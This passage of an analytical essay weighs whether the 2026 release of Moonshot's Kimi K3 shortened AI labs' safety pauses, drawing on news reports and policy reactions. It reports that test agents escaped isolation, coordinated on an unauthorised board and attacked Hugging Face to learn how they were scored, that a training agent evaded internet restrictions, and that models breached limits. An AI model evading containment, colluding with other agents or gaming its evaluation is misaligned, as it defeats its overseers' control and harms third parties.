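GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of restraint. In the spring of 2025, critics had accused OpenAI of letting launch dates decide how long it tested its models. But OpenAI cancelled Astra's planned October launch because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

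Staff at many AI companies also signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not bind their employers. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the industry seemed "sort of paused" at the frontier, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

The slowdown was brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. On 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the Intelligence Index. A day later, Artificial Analysis said Google was continuing to speed up its releases.

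### The attack disclosed on the same day

The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test whose agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended three days before K3 came out, so K3 cannot have caused it.

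The Hugging Face attack is a far more serious confounder than any around R1. It gave OpenAI an urgent reason to change its testing, which the end of Biden's AI order, for example, did not give any company. No choice of dates can separate the attack's effects from K3's, since the public learned of both within hours of each other.

Suppose K3 had no effect and the attack alone led OpenAI to stop training for 14 days. Suppose instead that the attack would have led to a 21-day stop, but OpenAI cut it by a week because Moonshot was catching up. Outsiders would see a 14-day pause in both cases, so they couldn't tell from its length whether K3 had eroded safety by shortening the pause by a third.

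The companies' own explanations are better evidence of why they paused than the dates are. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the August pause with the attack, and Anthropic acted after finding breaches by its own models. The broader pause in September followed another incident, in which an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Based on these documents, the incidents very probably caused the pauses, but the documents don't show whether the pauses would have been longer without K3.

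All the companies faced K3, but only some had disclosed a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had, and both paused. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash in the week after K3, and Artificial Analysis was already reviewing another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, on 5 August. This pattern is consistent with the incidents having caused the pauses, but Meta complicates it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may have alarmed Meta too.

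The episode counts against the strongest version of the racing argument, that no company can slow down while a Chinese rival is close, because two companies did slow down while K3 was on the market. It provides much less evidence about the ordinary case, where a rival catches up and nothing has gone wrong. R1 was closer to that case, so the events of summer 2026 can't be used to correct the findings about R1.

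### Who cited K3 against caution

David Sacks, who had used R1 to justify ending Biden's order, responded to K3 within a day. He said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about regulation in the United States, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the reason.

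Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought K3 and other open models might make the government question whether it should slow OpenAI and Anthropic by reviewing their models before release. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes several such reactions. thezvi expected some people to go further and demand that American companies remove their classifiers.

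All this was about rules, reviews and filters rather than training pauses. Sacks spoke a month before OpenAI announced its first training pause, so he could not have been objecting to it. No company or official is clearly on record as citing K3 against the pauses, though someone may have made the argument in private. By mid-August, as Siegler notes, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced American models before their wide release. Mollick had thought K3 might discourage roughly this kind of oversight.

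Officials directed their threats at Chinese companies instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese firms of stealing through distillation, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took a similar line (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*). Ball suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, for example by having an agency warn banks of possible backdoors. He later said he had meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation. Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (News Anyway, *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3*, 2026). The same week, a large part of the industry defended open models in its letter to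 policymakers. After R1, Sacks's case for lighter rules at home had been easy to reconcile with other politicians' restrictions on DeepSeek, but after K3, people close to the administration were arguing about whether to restrict Chinese models at all.

China did limit how much caution American executives would propose. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but wrote that the slowdown would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China, which she traces partly to the "DeepSeek shock", keeps increasing the lead people think the US needs, regardless of benchmark results.

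By Amodei's rule, K3 was a weak reason to oppose pauses as short as the ones in August. If Moonshot was four months behind, a complete two-week stop would have reduced the American lead by about an eighth, and OpenAI had stopped only part of its training.
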